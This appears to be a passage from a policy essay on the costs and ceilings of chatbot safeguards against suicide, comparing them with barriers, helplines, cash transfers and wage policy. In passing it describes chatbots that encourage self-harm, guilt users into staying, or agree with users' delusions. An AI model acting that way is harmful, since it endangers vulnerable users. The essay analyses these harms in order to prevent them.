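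Measures other than barriers can also be cost-effective. *Economic evaluations of preventive interventions for self-harm and suicide* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies and found inconsistent results for means restriction. Bridge barriers and pesticide restrictions were cost-effective, but barriers at cliffs and on Hong Kong railway platforms were not. Telephone and chat helplines saved money in Australia and Belgium, and postcards or phone calls to people who had harmed themselves were mostly cost-effective. These results strengthen the case for connecting chatbot users to people, provided the services have staff to take the calls.

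These figures don't include the cost of a chatbot safeguard, but they provide a target. A company that spent $20 million a year on handovers would have to prevent about 18 deaths a year to match the cost per death prevented at the Australian bridges. That may be achievable with hundreds of millions of users, but no company has published the follow-up data needed to show whether handovers prevent that many deaths.

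### What social policies cost

Economic reviews of suicide prevention mostly leave out income and employment policies. The only types of population-wide measure Le and colleagues found were means restriction, awareness training and media guidelines. Another review, *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, included a measure only if its main goal was to reduce suicides, which helps explain the gap. Governments raise wages for other reasons, so this rule excludes wage increases.

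A rough calculation shows how much depends on the accounting. Dow and colleagues estimated that raising the American minimum wage and the tax credit for low-paid workers by 10% would prevent more than 700 suicides a year. Their separate results suggest that the credit would account for about 370 of these. If the larger credit cost the government $6 billion a year, a round figure for illustration, each death prevented would cost about $16 million, about 14 times as much as at the Australian bridges.

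But low-paid families receive the $6 billion and spend it on rent, food and other things they need. If those benefits were worth 95 cents on the dollar, only $300 million would be left as the cost of preventing suicides, or about $800,000 per death prevented. Counting the benefits to families therefore changes the policy from a very expensive way to prevent suicide to a fairly cheap one.

Cash transfers prevent more suicides per dollar in poorer countries. The fall in Indonesia, 0.36 suicides per 100,000 people a year, amounts to one death prevented for every 280,000 residents, of whom about 28,000 lived in households that received payments. If the payments had cost $30 a year for each person in those households, again a hypothetical figure, each death prevented would have cost about $830,000, without counting the money's other benefits.

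Counting only suicides leaves out many of a policy's effects. *A Framework for Public Health Action* (Frieden, 2010) links lower poverty to better nutrition and housing and to less heart disease, drug use and violence. Barriers also have uncounted benefits, since a suicide in a public place can affect witnesses for years. But the omission is larger for social policies, because preventing suicide is a small part of what they do. For chatbot restrictions, a count of deaths would also leave out a harm, the comfort that some users lose.

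### The ceiling on what safeguards can prevent

A safeguard that only removes harm cannot prevent more harm than the chatbot causes. The attributable fraction among users gives part of the answer, but the share of all cases in a population also depends on how many people are exposed. Epidemiologists calculate the population attributable fraction as

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

where p is the proportion of people exposed and RR is again the relative risk.

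Suppose 10% of a population of one million is exposed, and exposure multiplies the risk of suicide by 1.5. If the rate without exposure is 10 per 100,000 a year, there will be 90 suicides a year among the 900,000 unexposed people and 15 among the 100,000 exposed people, instead of 10. Five of the 105 deaths, or 4.8%, are therefore due to the exposure. A safeguard that prevented 44% of those five, as in one of the displacement examples, would prevent about 2.1% of all the deaths.

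All of these inputs are illustrative. The 10% happens to match the share of American adults who use chatbots for emotional support, but nobody has measured the relative risk for suicide. The table shows results for different values of both numbers, with the 44% unchanged, in a country with 50,000 suicides a year, close to the American total.

| People exposed | Relative risk | Most that removing the harm could prevent | Prevented by the safeguard | Deaths prevented per year |
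|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 110 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 220 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 4.8% | 2.1% | 1,050 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 4.8% | 2.1% | 1,050 |
| 1% | 10 | 8.3% | 3.6% | 1,800 |
| 10% | 3 | 16.7% | 7.3% | 3,700 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, so anyone who confidently calls chatbot safeguards trivial, or the main answer to suicide, is guessing at the relative risk. Two rows have the same ceiling for different reasons. If half the population faces a 10% higher risk, the company needs to change how the chatbot behaves in ordinary conversations. If 1% of people face ten times the risk, finding them and offering human help makes more sense.

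A safeguard with a low ceiling can still be a good investment. Preventing 220 deaths a year for $50 million, for example, would be excellent value. Reducing poverty or isolation may have a much higher ceiling, but a policy that reduces either only slightly can prevent fewer deaths than a safeguard that nearly halves a small risk. Dow and colleagues expect their two policies to prevent about 700 suicides, which is between the figures in the second and third rows of the table.

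The formula leaves out any deaths that a chatbot prevents by connecting people with care. If chatbots protect more people than they harm, RR is below 1 and the fraction is negative, meaning that removing chatbots would increase deaths. The ceiling also differs by type of harm. For dependence on chatbots it is 100%, because nobody becomes dependent on a chatbot without using one. Safeguards and design rules could in principle prevent all such dependence while making little difference to the national suicide rate.

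### Why "upstream" does not always mean more effective

Advocates of social policy often call it "upstream" and assume that acting earlier in the chain of causes prevents more harm. Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, partly supports this view. He arranges public health measures in a pyramid of five tiers, with the broadest at the base. He did not discuss chatbots, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

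| Tier | Frieden's examples | Measures against chatbot-linked harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Social and economic conditions (base) | Less poverty, better education | Cash payments, higher wages |
| 2. Changes to the context | Clean water, safer roads and vehicles | Withholding details of suicide methods, banning farewells that induce guilt |
| 3. Long-lasting protection | Immunisation | Storing medicines securely at home |
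| 4. Clinical care | Treating high blood pressure | Therapy, care from a crisis team |
| 5. Counselling and education (top) | Advice on diet | Helpline banners, break reminders |

Frieden argues that the base tier, changing a whole society's economic conditions, has the greatest potential, but governments seldom manage it. He calls the second tier, changes to the context, "generally the most effective public health actions". These changes achieve more in practice because people benefit unless they make an effort to avoid them. A safer car, for example, protects drivers without requiring them to earn more or drive better.

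Improving socioeconomic conditions, the base of Frieden's pyramid, can also have mixed results. Frieden notes that economic development brings more heart disease and more traffic deaths as people eat, smoke and drive more. Likewise, a lonely person with more money may get relief from debt but also buy a better phone and subscribe to a companion app.

The measures at the top of the pyramid are generally the least effective, but they need the least political commitment. School programmes against smoking have stayed more popular than tobacco taxes, despite consistent evidence that the programmes do little. All 12 state laws on companion chatbots require crisis referrals, which belong near the top unless someone makes sure the user reaches care. Far fewer laws address the design of ordinary conversations.

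The pyramid is a way of thinking and cannot show which chatbot policy will work. What belongs in each tier is also open to dispute. Frieden puts clinical care in the fourth tier, while *The Community Resiliency Model, an interoceptive awareness tool*, which adapts the pyramid to mental health, puts universal access to mental health resources at the base.

The systems scientist Donella Meadows ordered interventions differently in *Leverage Points* (1999), an essay on twelve places to intervene in a system. She ranked changes to numbers, such as taxes and subsidies, as the weakest. Changes to who has access to information ranked higher, changes to the rules higher still, and changes to the system's goal above all three. In her ranking, a higher minimum wage counts as a change to a number, although advocates call it upstream. Making a company liable for harm changes a rule. A company would change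 the goal if it judged a chatbot by how users are doing a month later instead of how often they return.

Meadows also thought that slowing a process that feeds on itself usually does more than strengthening the checks against it. The exchange of delusional messages between a user and an agreeable chatbot is such a process. By her reasoning, a company should train the chatbot to agree less before investing in detecting users who have already lost touch with reality.

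Her ranking was tentative, and the cash payments in Indonesia show that changing a number can save lives. She also warned that people who find a powerful leverage point often push it the wrong way. Liability could be an example if it leads companies to end conversations with suicidal users rather than improve them.

### Do quick fixes crowd out deeper reform?

Some critics accept that a safeguard may help but still oppose it because they think it will use up money or political will. The psychiatrist John Kruse objected to the Golden Gate barrier on financial grounds. He suggested that $5 trigger locks for every gun in California, with a public campaign costing tens of millions of dollars, "may well save more lives". Trigger locks also restrict means, so his argument supports choosing the cheapest obstacle but gives no reason to favour work on root causes.

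Money for barriers often comes from budgets that would never have paid for therapy. According to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Funding*, transport agencies and the bridge's own revenue paid for nearly all of the net, and only $7 million of the $224 million came from state mental health funds. Maxwell reports that the proposed Barriers to Suicide Act would use money from a federal highway programme. Similarly, companies pay for most of their chatbots' safeguards, so cancelling a classifier would not free up money for a clinic.

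The argument about political will is harder to dismiss. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein distinguish between treating a problem as one of individual behaviour (the "i-frame") and as one of rules and institutions (the "s-frame"). Both had promoted the first approach for years, but they came to believe that it had produced small benefits and drawn attention away from taxes and regulation, which suited companies that wanted to avoid both. The oil company BP, for example, encouraged people to calculate their personal carbon footprints.

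Experiments give this some support. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments on climate policy, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy by default. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of a painless solution. When they explained how little the nudge would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax.

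The experiments recorded survey choices about energy, whereas a legislature has months to debate and can pass both measures. They also tested a nudge that left people free to opt out. A bridge barrier changes the surroundings and requires no action from the individual, which makes it a system-level measure in Chater and Loewenstein's own terms. A law that forbids every chatbot to encourage self-harm is also a system-level measure. Their criticism applies much better to break reminders, optional parental controls and helpline banners.

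Recent American laws give little sign so far that early, limited rules crowd out stricter ones. California and New York were among the first states to require reminders and crisis referrals, and both later passed stricter laws on design. The early rules may have created expertise and public attention that helped the later ones. But both states might have acted sooner or gone further without them, which nobody can observe. Because the later laws also concern the product, they do not show whether attention to chatbots has delayed spending on mental health care.

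The experiments also suggest that legislators who propose a safeguard could publish an estimate of the share of harm it might prevent, with the range of uncertainty. An estimate of "perhaps 2%, and possibly much less" would give their colleagues little reason to think the problem is solved.

### When a safeguard is worth the effort

A safeguard does not have to meet every condition below, but the case for it weakens with each one it fails.

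- The chatbot adds something harmful that the company can identify, such as details of a suicide method, encouragement to self-harm or pressure not to leave.
- Users keep the help they value, as they do when a chatbot withholds dangerous details but continues the conversation.
- Few people at risk will leave because of it, or the products they would move to are at least as safe. Users are unlikely to quit an app because it no longer makes them feel guilty about saying goodbye.
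- It covers the main alternatives, including apps that other developers build on the same models.
- Someone can check that it still works after the next update, and can eventually follow what happens to users.
- It costs less per harm prevented than the next best use of the same money, including the cost to people who lose support.

A restriction mostly moves harm elsewhere when it removes a whole relationship, attached users can find a substitute in minutes, and the substitute has weaker protections. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s risked meeting all three conditions, so a fall in harm on Character.AI would be weak evidence that teenagers were safer. The ban would be a better use of effort if app stores enforced it too and the company helped each teenager find a person to talk to.

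These conditions also affect what to do next, because the cheapest improvements come first. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide is worth doing even if chatbots cause few deaths. Once the main products reliably avoid this, spending another million dollars on refining refusals may prevent less harm than spending it on counsellors for the users those products refer.
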